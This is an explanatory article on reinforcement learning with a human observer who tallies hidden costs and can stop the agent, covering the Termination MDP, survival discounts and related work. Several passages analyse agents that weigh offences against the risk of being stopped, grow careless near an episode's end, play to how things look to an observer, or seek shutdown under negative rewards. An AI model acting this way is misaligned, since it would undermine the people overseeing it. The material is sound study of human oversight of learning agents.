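# Reinforcement learning under an outside observer who remembers the agent's past and can stop it

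## What is ordinary reinforcement learning, and where does an outside observer come in?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program is called the agent, and the world it acts on is called the environment. After each decision, the agent receives a number called the reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Examples include a robot learning to walk, a program learning to play chess, and a car learning to drive.

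In textbook reinforcement learning, only the reward separates good behaviour from bad. In practice, people can often stop the agent. A passenger can take over from a self-driving car, a user can close a recommendation app, and an operator can shut down the controller of a cooling plant. Any of them may do so for reasons that the reward leaves out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models this situation as a Termination Markov Decision Process (TerMDP), which is an ordinary decision process plus one outside observer who can end the run.

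### A car, some trucks and two lanes

The usual formal model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action.

One example is a car on a two-lane road with slow trucks. There are two states (the car's lane is clear, or a truck blocks it) and two actions (stay in the lane, or change to the other one). The rules below are made up, but they define a complete MDP.

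| State | Action | Reward | Chance the lane is clear next | Chance it is blocked next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Stay | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Clear | Change | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blocked | Stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blocked | Change | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The car earns a point for every step at full speed. When it changes lanes, it loses one step's reward but always ends up on open road.

An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one trip, and the horizon is the greatest number of steps an episode can last. An episode ends in a terminal state, which gives no reward and which the agent cannot leave. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

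In most work on reinforcement learning, later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a point three steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73 points now.

The Bellman equation ties all this together. The best achievable value of a state equals the reward for the best action now, plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads:

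V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s,a) + γ × Σ P(s′|s,a) × V(s′) ]

Here R(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The equation is useful because it replaces an endless sum of future rewards with a relation between each state and the states that can follow it.

Try it on the car, with the policy "stay when clear, change when blocked" and γ = 0.9:

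V(clear) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V(clear) + 0.2 × V(blocked)]

V(blocked) = 0 + 0.9 × V(clear)

Solving the two equations gives V(clear) ≈ 8.47 and V(blocked) ≈ 7.63. Waiting behind the truck for one step is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 8.47 + 0.5 × 7.63), about 7.25, which is less than 7.63. Leaving a clear lane is worth 7.63, which is less than 8.47. Neither alternative is better, so the policy is optimal. The car should swerve around every truck it meets, however often that happens, because the reward has no penalty for swerving.

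Most real problems are far too big for this. If the state is a camera image, nobody can write out the table. Policy-gradient training instead stores the policy as a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each action. After the agent runs some episodes, the algorithm adds up the reward that followed each action, then adjusts the network to make actions with high totals more likely. This requires no table of transition probabilities. The totals are noisy, however, because they also depend on luck and on the agent's later actions. A common remedy, explained in Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the total reward expected from the state where the action was taken, and train on the difference.

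### The discount as a chance of surviving

The discount factor can look like a mathematical convenience, or like plain impatience. It has another reading that matters much more here.

Suppose every reward counts in full, but after each step the run continues with probability γ and otherwise ends. The run reaches step k with probability γᵏ, so on average the agent collects the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on, which is the discounted sum. An agent that discounts by 0.9 therefore behaves just like one that doesn't discount but has a one in ten chance of stopping after each step. On this reading, the 8.47 above is the average number of full-speed steps the car takes before its run ends.

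On this reading, Murphy notes, an agent with γ = 0.95 that takes ten steps a second in effect expects to last about two seconds. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a γ of about 0.999998 for an industrial process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years.

The equivalence with a fixed γ holds only if the chance of ending doesn't depend on what the agent does. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that a constant discount may be inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives every pair of state and action its own probability of continuing. That is enough for a car that is more likely to break down on gravel than on asphalt, but not for one whose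 passenger counts lane changes and may stop the car, because the chance of continuing then also depends on past actions.

### Why an observer's memory breaks the model

The "Markov" in the name refers to the assumption that, once you know the present state and action, knowing the past doesn't help you predict what comes next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, treats this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. A state has the Markov property if it includes everything about the past that still makes a difference to the future.

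The two-lane road has the Markov property because whether the next stretch is clear depends only on the car's current lane and action, not on how the car got there. Suppose the outside observer is a passenger who doesn't mind an occasional lane change but loses patience as they add up, and who can end the trip.

The car might come up behind a truck after cruising in a clear lane for twenty steps, or after changing lanes four times in the last eight steps. The state is "blocked" in both cases. Suppose changing lanes now carries a 1% chance of the passenger ending the trip in the first case and a 40% chance in the second. The table has only one row for "blocked, change", so no single number in it can be right for both. An agent that settles on something in between, say 20%, will change lanes too rarely after a calm stretch and too often after a jerky one.

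Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so the theory already covers the passenger. The only new difficulty is that the passenger has a memory that the state doesn't record.

One fix is to enlarge the state until it holds the whole past. Murphy notes in a footnote that this is always possible, so the Markov assumption does not limit generality. But it quickly becomes impractical. Even the toy road, with its two states and two actions, allows 78,732 different ten-step histories, and an agent that treats each as a separate state will hardly ever see the same one twice. A shorter summary of the past would be enough. For this passenger, the state might only need an added counter of recent lane changes.

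But the agent would have to know that lane changes are the problem. The passenger might instead mind hard braking, following trucks closely, or several things in different degrees. Problems like this are called partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent has to use its observations to infer something hidden that affects what happens. The general problem is very hard to solve exactly, so it helps to assume something specific about what is hidden.

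Suppose, then, that the passenger's irritation were a single number. It still wouldn't fix the moment of the stop, because people don't snap at exactly the same point each time. What a model needs is a way to turn a score into a probability, and a standard choice is the logistic function:

ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of −4 gives about 2%, and a score of 4 gives about 98%. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so going from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 23 percentage points, while going from 4 to 5 raises it by about one. Statisticians use the same function to model yes-or-no outcomes, and whether a passenger ended the trip at a given step is one of these. The TerMDP uses it to convert the observer's running tally of dislikes into a chance of stopping.

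### Preferences that are hard to write down

A designer could put the passenger's dislikes into the reward. Sutton and Barto mention in passing that one might give a robot negative rewards "when somebody yells at it". For the car, the obvious choice is a small negative reward for each lane change.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed the reward functions in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They judged that 13 of them rewarded the agent for behaving in ways the designers thought would lead to good driving, and not only for good outcomes. One of the 13 penalised lane changes. Knox and colleagues point out that this would also discourage a car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

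A flat fine has a second defect. In the two-lane example, ignoring discounting, the car receives the same total fine for five lane changes in a minute as for five in an hour, but the passenger sees these very differently. A fine that depends only on the present state and action can't capture that difference, for the same reason that the transition table couldn't.

Knox and colleagues see a more general difficulty behind these failures. The quality of a drive depends on progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everybody nearby, and someone has to combine these into one number. The people with a stake in that number disagree, and how much each of them counts varies by region and vehicle. Knox and colleagues also found no established way to tell whether one such number serves those people better than another.

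Five years later, the problem remains. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that driving rewards are typically weighted sums, and warns that adding terms makes the weights harder to tune and can give the learner conflicting signals. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize sums that trade safety for comfort or speed. They rank the objectives instead of adding them, which led to fewer collisions than their baselines in the driving simulator Carla. But ranking helps only with objectives the designer already knows about, so it can't account for a dislike that the passenger never mentioned.

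The TerMDP is meant to fill this gap. Its eight authors, from the Technion in Israel, Nvidia Research and Bar-Ilan University, presented it in 2022 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They reason that people who can't spell out what they want from an agent can still stop it when they have had enough, so the agent should learn their unstated preferences from the stops. Their examples are passengers in autonomous vehicles, users of recommender systems, employees who quit, and operators who watch over factories and data-centre cooling. In the recommender case, a shop may push its best-selling items because they bring in revenue. Repeating them, or showing the user something offensive, gradually erodes goodwill until the user leaves, though no single recommendation need be the cause.

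Under this proposal, someone still has to write a reward for the task itself. Tennenholtz and colleagues built a driving game for their experiments, a larger version of the two-lane road, with five lanes and no end. The agent earns reward for overtaking other vehicles, and it has to work out from the stops only what the passenger objects to that the reward leaves out.

A stop also doesn't always mean that the agent did something wrong. Tennenholtz and colleagues give the example of a passenger who stops a car that is driving safely, because its manoeuvre would be dangerous for a human driver, even though the car can easily handle it. The stop is good evidence of what this passenger will tolerate but poor evidence of whether the car was driving safely.

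The decision to stop also takes little effort from the observer, who needs no scoring scheme or explanation, but it gives the agent only a yes or a no. By the time the passenger ends the trip, the lane changes that led to that decision may be dozens of steps in the past. The loss does affect policy-gradient training, since a shorter run collects less reward, but it lowers the totals for actions that didn't bother the passenger as well as those that did. To tell them apart, the agent needs some assumption about how a history of small annoyances leads the observer to stop.

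## How does the model describe an observer who remembers?

The TerMDP rests on the assumption that the observer's annoyances add up over an episode. The higher the total, the more likely the observer is to stop the agent.

A TerMDP has six parts, written (S, A, P, R, H, c). The first five are the states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and horizon of an ordinary decision process, with every reward between 0 and 1. The sixth is the hidden cost c(s,a), which measures how much the observer dislikes action a in state s.

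The agent sees its states, actions and rewards, but never sees c. The stopping formula also needs a tolerance b, which Tennenholtz and colleagues call the bias and leave out of the list. The tolerance sets how large the total has to get before a stop becomes likely, and the agent doesn't know it either.

### One step of an episode

Step h goes like this:

1. The agent sees the state and picks an action.
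2. It collects the reward for that action, and keeps it whatever happens next.
3. The observer ends the episode with probability ρ(C − b), where ρ is the logistic function and C is the accumulated cost, the sum of the hidden costs of all earlier steps.
4. If the observer stops the agent, the agent falls into a terminal state that pays nothing for the rest of the episode. If not, the environment moves to a new state according to P, and the observer adds the latest action's cost to C.

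Written out, the chance of a stop at step h is

ρ(C − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − C)), with C = c(s₁,a₁) + … + c(s₍h−1₎,a₍h−1₎)

Tennenholtz and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the latest action counts. Their main text includes the action the agent has just taken in the sum, but the sum ends one step earlier in the appendix where they prove that the total can replace the whole history. It also ends one step earlier in *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, where Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023) restate the TerMDP as a special case of a wider model. The steps above use this shorter sum, so an action starts to count against the agent one step after it happens.

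This makes little difference except at the end of an episode. The agent loses no reward if it is stopped at step H, because it has already collected its last one. The delay therefore makes the last two actions of a full-length episode free of risk, instead of only the last one.

An episode can also end without the observer stopping it. In the driving game that Tennenholtz and colleagues built, hitting another car ends the episode. A crash depends only on the current state and action, so it belongs in P.

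### A passenger who dislikes coins

In one version of that game, coins are scattered on the road and the simulated passenger wants the car to avoid them. The car can detect the coins but receives no signal that they matter. Each coin it collects has a hidden cost of 1, and the tolerance is 6.

| Coins so far | C − b | Chance of a stop at each step | Chance of lasting 30 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
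| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | 93% |
| 1 | −5 | 0.67% | 82% |
| 2 | −4 | 1.8% | 58% |
| 3 | −3 | 4.7% | 23% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 2% |
| 5 | −1 | 27% | under 0.01% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | about one in a billion |

The figures in the last column hold if the car collects no more coins and the passenger forgets none. A car with three coins has only a 4.7% chance of being stopped at the next step, but it faces that chance again at every step, and most such cars are stopped within 30 steps.

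The hidden cost raises the odds of a stop (the chance of a stop divided by the chance of no stop), which are e^(C − b). Each coin therefore multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, at every later step, and an action with a cost of 0.5 multiplies them by about 1.6. The model can also represent an unforgivable act, since a single cost of 6 would immediately raise a spotless car's chance of being stopped from 0.25% to 50%.

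The model can also describe a passenger with a firm limit. Multiplying the costs and the tolerance by ten makes the chance of a stop at each step about 0.005% after five coins, 50% after six and 99.995% after seven.

The formula also fits the example of the car behind the truck. With a passenger tolerance of 4.6 and a cost of 1.05 per lane change, it gives a 1% risk of a stop after a calm stretch and a 40% risk after four recent lane changes.

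However, the formula can't produce a stopping chance of exactly zero. A car that never touches a coin still lasts only about 400 steps on average before the passenger stops it for no reason. If all the hidden costs are zero, only this background risk remains. It is the same at every step, so the TerMDP becomes an ordinary decision process with a fixed discount factor.

Tennenholtz and colleagues mistakenly print that discount factor as ρ(−b), which is the chance of a stop. It should be the chance of surviving, 1 − ρ(−b). With a tolerance of 6, the printed formula gives 0.0025 and the correct one gives 0.9975. An agent with the first discount factor would care about almost nothing beyond its next reward, while an agent with the second would value a reward 30 steps away at 93% of its full worth. The error does not recur in their later formula for the discount factor, 1 − ρ(C − b).

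### Making amends, and forgetting

Hidden costs can be negative, which Tennenholtz and colleagues intend for satisfactory behaviour that makes up for earlier mistakes. Suppose the passenger likes it when the car lets somebody merge, and each time this happens it has a cost of −1. After three coins, doing this twice lowers the total from 3 to 1, and the chance of a stop from 4.7% to 0.67% per step.

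Because a sum ignores order, a courtesy can offset an offence that comes later. A car that starts the trip with three courtesies can then collect three coins and be no worse off than a car that has done nothing. Some passengers judge this way, but others would be harder on a car that drove well and then got careless. This issue doesn't arise with the costs that Tennenholtz and colleagues wrote for their test games, because every offence adds 1 and nothing lowers the total.

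In the basic model, the observer remembers everything until the episode ends. Over a long episode, even rare offences eventually push the total cost past any tolerance. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore add a memory window, w, and count only the costs from the last w steps. The basic model is the case where w equals the horizon.

In the coin game, the window length w is 30 of the car's decisions. If the car picks up one coin every ten steps, the total levels off at 3, and the car has an 18% chance of lasting 60 steps. That chance would be 0.6% without the window, because the total would keep climbing.

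Thirty steps may be about right for real people watching this game. Tennenholtz and colleagues also had five human supervisors watch recorded drives and stop the car when it made them uncomfortable. Of the window lengths they tried for predicting those stops, 35 steps worked best.

With a window, a coin counts in full for 30 steps and then not at all, so the chance of a stop can fall from 4.7% to 1.8% while the car does nothing special. The 2023 model by Tennenholtz and colleagues can instead let old events fade by a fixed factor at every step. Fading is also easier to track, because the new total depends only on the old total and the latest cost, whereas with a window you need to know when each event happened.

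### Observers who don't fit

Tennenholtz and colleagues regard the assumption that costs add up as the main limitation of their model. They defend it by pointing to how well it did on their human supervisors' stops, and by noting that research on inferring people's goals from their behaviour relies on a similar assumption.

Adding up a cost for each step fails when the observer objects to a combination of actions. The supervisors often stopped a car that was switching lanes back and forth for no apparent reason rather than to overtake. A fixed cost per lane change can't express that distinction. The game partly avoids the problem because its state includes the last four time steps. A quick swerve left and right fits inside one state and can have its own cost, but pointless weaving over twenty steps is too long to fit.

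In the more recent *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and took over when they thought it needed help. The robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not the person stepped in, but a lack of progress over the preceding steps distinguished the takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted a rule in which the person takes over with one fixed probability when recent progress falls below a threshold, and with another otherwise. On held-out data, the rule caught 61% of the takeovers, but fewer than one in five of the moments it flagged were actual takeovers. The result is less surprising because the participants knew that they should step in when progress was insufficient.

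The study supports the idea that observers remember, and it is also compatible with them adding up a hidden cost from each step. Progress over a window is the sum of the progress made at each step, so a step's hidden cost could be the ground it loses. The logistic curve fits less well. In the TerMDP, a stop becomes nearly certain as the total cost rises, but under the fitted rule the chance of a takeover stays the same however much ground the robot loses.

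The observer's standards are also fixed across episodes. In the full definition, c may vary with the step number, so a passenger can be touchier at the end of a trip than at the start, but the pattern must be the same on every trip. The model therefore excludes a passenger who gets used to the car over several weeks, and a control room where the night shift is stricter than the day shift. *GAINS* (2026), which presents a method for training robots on human corrections, lists fatigue, slow reactions and subjective judgement as reasons why people step in at different times in similar situations. Because stops in the TerMDP are random, it can account for some of this variation, but not for a steady drift, which would make the costs the agent learned last month wrong today.

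The model also assumes that the observer judges the true state and the true action. This isn't the case for a passenger who can't see what the car's sensors detect, or for an operator who watches a few dials. Such observers react to how things look, which gives the agent an incentive to take appearances into account. The observer may also know more than the agent does. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies drones whose steering policy can be overridden by a pilot or an onboard safety system. It notes that the safety system may detect hazards missing from the traffic data that the policy receives. An override for such a hazard would appear random given the policy's data.

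The TerMDP's observer doesn't plan, either. It reacts to the total with a fixed probability, and never stops the agent early to influence its later behavior or waits to see what the agent will do. The model therefore excludes a customer who threatens to leave just to get a discount, and anyone who wants to sabotage the agent. Tennenholtz and colleagues warn that people might behave adversarially to mislead the agent.

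In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) give the observer a goal. A person watches a trained agent and wants the two of them together to earn as much reward as possible. The person can take over for a fixed number of steps, at a penalty, after which the agent resumes. To decide well whether to take over, the person has to predict what the agent would otherwise do. They call this a TerMDP too, but their c is the penalty for a takeover rather than a hidden dislike, and the stop is only temporary.

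In the 2022 model, a stop ends the episode, and the next one begins with a total of zero, so the observer remembers nothing from earlier episodes. Takeovers don't fit this model, because the agent gets control back in the middle of the run, which can be dangerous. In simulations by Conrad and colleagues, a drone that relied on its memory of recent events had a higher risk of collision after an override, even when the override had dealt with the original hazard. By then, its memory had filled up with the results of manoeuvres it hadn't chosen. The best of their redesigned policies, which take the interruption into account, had 74% fewer collisions after overrides than the standard policy. An agent trained in a TerMDP would never practise regaining control, because a stop ends its episode.

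Other stops last longer than an episode. Tennenholtz and colleagues give a user who deletes an app and an employee who quits as examples of their model, but neither comes back the next day having forgotten the past. One way to make these cases fit is to treat each user's whole time with the app as a single episode, with a new user in the next. But then every user must have the same hidden costs and the same tolerance.

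## How does the risk of being stopped change what the agent should do?

If the agent knows the hidden costs and the tolerance, it has nothing left to learn about the observer. It only has to plan which offences are worth the extra risk of being stopped.

Without a passenger, the car on the two-lane road did best by changing lanes whenever a truck blocked it. Suppose it now carries a passenger with a tolerance of 6, who counts 1 for each lane change and never forgets one, on a trip with no fixed end and no discounting. If the car still changes lanes for every truck, it collects about 21 points on average before the passenger stops it. If it waits behind every truck, it collects about 289. The best policy is to wait while the total is 5 or less, and to change lanes for every truck once the total reaches 6. The passenger would presumably welcome the waiting more than the lane changes at high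 totals, but both follow from the same calculation.

### The running total as part of the state

The agent could plan with its whole history as the state, but Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, when the costs are known, it only needs the ordinary state s and the accumulated cost C. They combine these into an augmented state, (s, C).

Taking action a in state (s, C) changes the total from C to C + c(s,a). The reward, the chance of a stop and the next state don't depend on how the agent reached that total, so the process is Markov again.

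The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, only the immediate reward is left, so the best action depends only on the current state. Now suppose that from step h + 1 onward, the best achievable reward depends only on the state and the total. At step h, the agent chooses the action that maximizes its immediate reward plus the average of those later values. Two cars in the same state with the same total face the same rewards and chances, however they got there, so they have the same best action. The same argument then applies to step h − 1, and so on back to the start.

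An agent that remembers everything therefore can't do better than one that remembers only the total. On the toy road, the agent only needs to distinguish at most 22 pairs of state and total, instead of 78,732 ten-step histories.

The proof doesn't carry over to an observer with a memory window. Two cars can each have three coins inside a 30-step window and 30 steps left to drive, but different expected scores. The expected score is about 27 points if the coins are just about to drop out of the window, and about 16 if the car has just collected them. The windowed total alone therefore isn't enough to distinguish the two cars. The neural-network method that Tennenholtz and colleagues tested adds only this total to the state, so it is an approximation even when its cost estimates are perfect.

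Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, show that an imperfect summary of the history can suffice if it predicts the next observation nearly as well as the whole history does. For a never-ending process with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that if the two predictions never differ by more than ε, the values learned from the summary are off by at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, no value can exceed 100, yet an ε of 0.01 already allows an error of 100. The theorem helps identify what a summary should preserve, but it gives little assurance that any particular summary will work well.

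### The survival discount

With the augmented state in hand, the Bellman equation needs only one change. The agent collects its present reward for certain, and everything after that counts only if the observer doesn't stop it. The fixed discount factor γ therefore gives way to the probability of surviving the step, 1 − ρ(C − b):

Vₕ(s,C) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + (1 − ρ(C − b)) × Σ P(s′|s,a) × Vₕ₊₁(s′, C + c(s,a)) ]

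Tennenholtz and colleagues' version, the Termination Bellman equation, evaluates a given policy instead of picking the best action. A reward several steps away is multiplied by the survival discounts of all the steps in between. With a tolerance of 6 and no past offences, a reward ten steps away keeps 98% of its value. After three offences it keeps 62%, and after six it keeps 0.1%. An agent that has offended a lot should therefore be more short-sighted than one that hasn't.

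This discount also differs from γ in that the agent can influence it. Each costly action raises C to C + c(s,a), which lowers the chance of surviving each later step.

The equation published in the main text of the paper omits the tolerance b. This is harmless if the total starts at −b, as Tennenholtz and colleagues have it in part of their appendix. If the total starts at 0, the equation gives a car with no offences a 50% chance of being stopped at each step, when the chance should be 0.25%. The appendix version includes b. Both versions add the cost of the next action, c(s′,a′), whereas the equation above adds c(s,a). The published versions are correct only if C already includes the cost of the current action.

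The survival discount also has to replace the stops in the calculation. The equation already averages over the risk of being stopped, so the sum of discounted rewards should run over an uninterrupted episode. A program that discounts for survival and also counts zero reward after each real stop counts the same risk twice. For a car with three offences and 30 steps left, at one point per step, that would lower the estimated value from 16.2 to 10.2.

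### Planning on a grid

If the hidden costs can be any real numbers, their total can take too many values to store in a table. Tennenholtz and colleagues round each cost down to the nearest multiple of a small step Δ, so every total is also a multiple of Δ. Rounding down makes the observer look slightly more patient than it is, so the planner slightly overestimates the value of every policy. They prove that the overestimate is at most H³Δ/2, where H is the horizon.

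The bound comes from adding up small errors. Rounding shifts each cost by at most Δ, so after h steps the total is off by at most hΔ. The logistic curve never rises faster than 1/4 per unit, which limits the resulting error in the chance of a stop at each step. A wrong stop loses the agent at most H points.

Guaranteeing a loss of at most one point over 30 steps requires a grid spacing of at most 0.000074. If every cost lies between −1 and 1, that spacing allows about 27,000 different costs and 810,000 different totals. Tennenholtz and colleagues put the computation on the order of H³AS²N², where H is the number of steps, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of possible costs. For a fixed accuracy, N grows in proportion to H³, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the computation by 512.

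That is more pessimistic than necessary, because the formula allows a move from any total to any other, while each action leads to just one new total. A planner that uses this fact needs only about H²AS²N operations, and doubling the horizon then multiplies the work by 32.

When no cost is negative, the planner can also stop counting once the total is high enough that a stop is almost certain. In the 30-step example with a tolerance of 6, it can treat all totals above about 14 as the same. If every cost is a whole number, as in the coin game, a grid with a spacing of 1 is exact. Thirty steps then produce only 31 possible totals, and a laptop can plan for this passenger almost instantly.

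### The price of one more offence

In this example, the passenger again dislikes coins and forgets nothing. The tolerance is 6, and the car earns one point per step and commits no further offences. The table shows how much the car can expect to earn in its last 30 steps, and how much less it would expect to earn with one more offence in its total. For comparison, it also gives that loss with 5 and with 300 steps left.

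| Offences so far | Expected reward, 30 steps left | Price of one more, 5 steps left | Price of one more, 30 steps left | Price of one more, 300 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.9 | 0.04 | 1.7 | 82.5 |
| 1 | 27.3 | 0.11 | 3.9 | 74.1 |
| 2 | 23.3 | 0.28 | 7.2 | 34.3 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 0.61 | 8.0 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

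With 30 steps left, one more offence most reduces a car's chance of finishing the trip when the car already has a few offences, but fewer than five. A car with a clean record will probably finish even after another offence, while a car with five will probably be stopped within a few steps whatever it does.

Suppose the car could, just once, earn a bonus of 5 points by committing an offence. (Dividing every reward by six would bring the bonus within the model's range without changing any decision.) The car should take the bonus if it has no offences or one, refuse it at two or three, and take it at four or more. The one-step delay before an offence counts slightly reduces how much future reward the car loses by offending, but changes none of these choices.

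Which offence loses the agent the most points depends on how much time remains. With 300 steps left, it is the first offence, because it stays on the record for the whole trip. With five steps left, no offence loses the agent more than about a point. An agent that plans perfectly will therefore be most careful at the start of a long episode with a clean record, and careless near the end. Both effects would be weaker if the passenger remembered only recent offences, since a car with four offences could then clear its record by driving cleanly for a while.

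These numbers help to test a claim by Tennenholtz and colleagues, who write that avoiding stops and maximising reward may look like conflicting goals but are "in fact, aligned", because an agent that survives longer can collect more. That is true when everything else is equal. In the table, a lower total always means a higher expected reward.

Actions that change the risk of being stopped usually change the reward too. When the car with four offences takes the bonus, it maximises its reward but raises its chance of being stopped at each later step from 12% to 27%. A car whose only goal was to avoid being stopped would refuse the bonus, whatever its number of offences. The reward-maximising agent accepts the higher risk whenever the extra reward is large enough. Being stopped is bad under both goals, but they differ in how much reward the agent should give up to avoid it.

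### Why the rewards have to be positive

Even that limited agreement depends on the sign of the rewards. Designers often give an agent a small penalty for every step to make it hurry. If the car loses a point per step instead of earning one, every value in the table changes sign. The expected score is then −28.9 points for a car with no offences and −2.0 for a car with six, so the best plan is to grab coins until the passenger ends the trip.

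*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this. The paper studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and a simpler version that already knows its environment. It shows that an agent whose interaction simply ends behaves exactly like one that enters a permanent state with zero reward, which is how the TerMDP represents a stop. If all rewards are zero or more, the agent that knows its environment avoids actions that are certain to cause termination, provided that some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it seeks termination whenever it can.

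Martin and colleagues find this surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best. When every run has the same length, each policy gains the same amount. Here the agent receives the constant only while it keeps running, so the constant acts as a bonus for survival. The TerMDP avoids the suicidal case by requiring rewards between 0 and 1. The driving game avoids it too, since the car gets no negative reward, even for a crash.

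The size of the rewards matters even when they are all positive. If the car gets two points per step instead of one and the bonus stays at 5, the loss from each offence in the table doubles, and the car refuses the bonus at one to four offences instead of at two and three. A designer who adds a point per step for an unrelated reason therefore makes the car more cautious around its passenger, even though the passenger's preferences haven't changed. This means the right amount of caution can't be determined from the stops alone.

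### Penalties and limits

A TerMDP represents the observer's wishes only in the probability that the episode continues. The reward doesn't include them, so a car that is about to be stopped can lose almost nothing by committing an offence. Several other methods represent the observer's wishes elsewhere.

The simplest approach is to subtract a fixed penalty when the observer stops the agent. Tennenholtz and colleagues use this as one of their baselines, with mixed results. The designer then decides how bad a stop is, instead of leaving it to the reward the agent loses. With 30 steps left, a penalty of 10 points raises the loss from a first offence from 1.7 to 2.8, and from a third from 7.2 to 10.6, but from a fifth only from 4.5 to 4.7. The penalty barely affects a car that will almost certainly incur it anyway, so it doesn't help when the agent has little to lose.

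A penalty for being stopped can offset the incentive to seek a stop that negative rewards create. If the agent loses a point every step, a penalty of more than about 30 means it gains nothing by being stopped with 30 steps left. But somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, and a very large one can teach the agent to avoid any useful work that carries risk. Like the stop itself, the penalty doesn't show which earlier actions led to the stop.

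Constrained decision processes express the observer's wishes as explicit limits. The agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of each cost below a threshold. Both the costs and the thresholds have to be stated in advance, so the method won't work for a passenger who can't describe what is wrong. A limit on the average also allows some trips to go far over it, as long as other trips bring the average down.

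Sometimes no penalty per unit of cost can replace such a limit. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a small example. An agent starts in the left or the right of two states. On the left, it can stay for no reward, or move right for a main reward of 1 and a side reward of −1. On the right, it gets 1 of each. Only the first step counts, and the average side reward must not be negative.

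Suppose the agent starts on the left three times out of four. If it always moves, the average side reward is −0.5, which breaks the rule. If it never moves, it leaves part of its allowance unused. The best policy is to move one time in three, which earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0.25 for never moving. Replacing the limit with a weight on the side reward does not reliably produce this policy. The agent always moves at any weight below 1 and always stays at any weight above 1. At exactly 1, the correct policy is only one of many that maximise the combined reward, and nothing leads the agent to pick it.

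One solution is again to add to the state, this time the weights on the rewards. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) lets these weights change while the agent runs, and proves that the resulting actions are samples from the optimal policy, even where no fixed combination of the rewards would produce that policy.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) comes even closer to the TerMDP. It adds the accumulated cost to the state and reduces the reward when that cost exceeds a limit. Seeing the exact total helps the agent work out which actions caused a violation. However, this agent receives the costs, whereas the TerMDP's agent would have to infer them.

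How harshly to penalise a violation is a separate choice. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that gives an infinitely negative reward once the agent breaks the limit. The paper replaces this with a bounded adjustment, which makes it possible to prove how much reward the agent loses while learning. If a passenger had an absolute limit of five coins, the infinite penalty would leave the first five unpenalised in themselves and rule out the sixth, whatever the reward. The logistic observer attaches a finite penalty to every coin, which seems closer to how an irritated passenger behaves but means that no offence is strictly forbidden.

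### What a reward can express

An alternative is to write the observer's wishes into the reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward function to a language, in which the numbers matter only because of the preferences they represent. One can then ask which preferences a given kind of reward can represent.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. It considers tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole runs, and proves that each kind includes some tasks that no such reward can capture.

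The clearest example has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. It may choose 1 then 2, or 2 then 1. If both policies are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state. But then choosing the same action twice is also optimal, which the task forbids. The instruction "always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for a similar reason, since the agent may pick any direction but has to stick with it.

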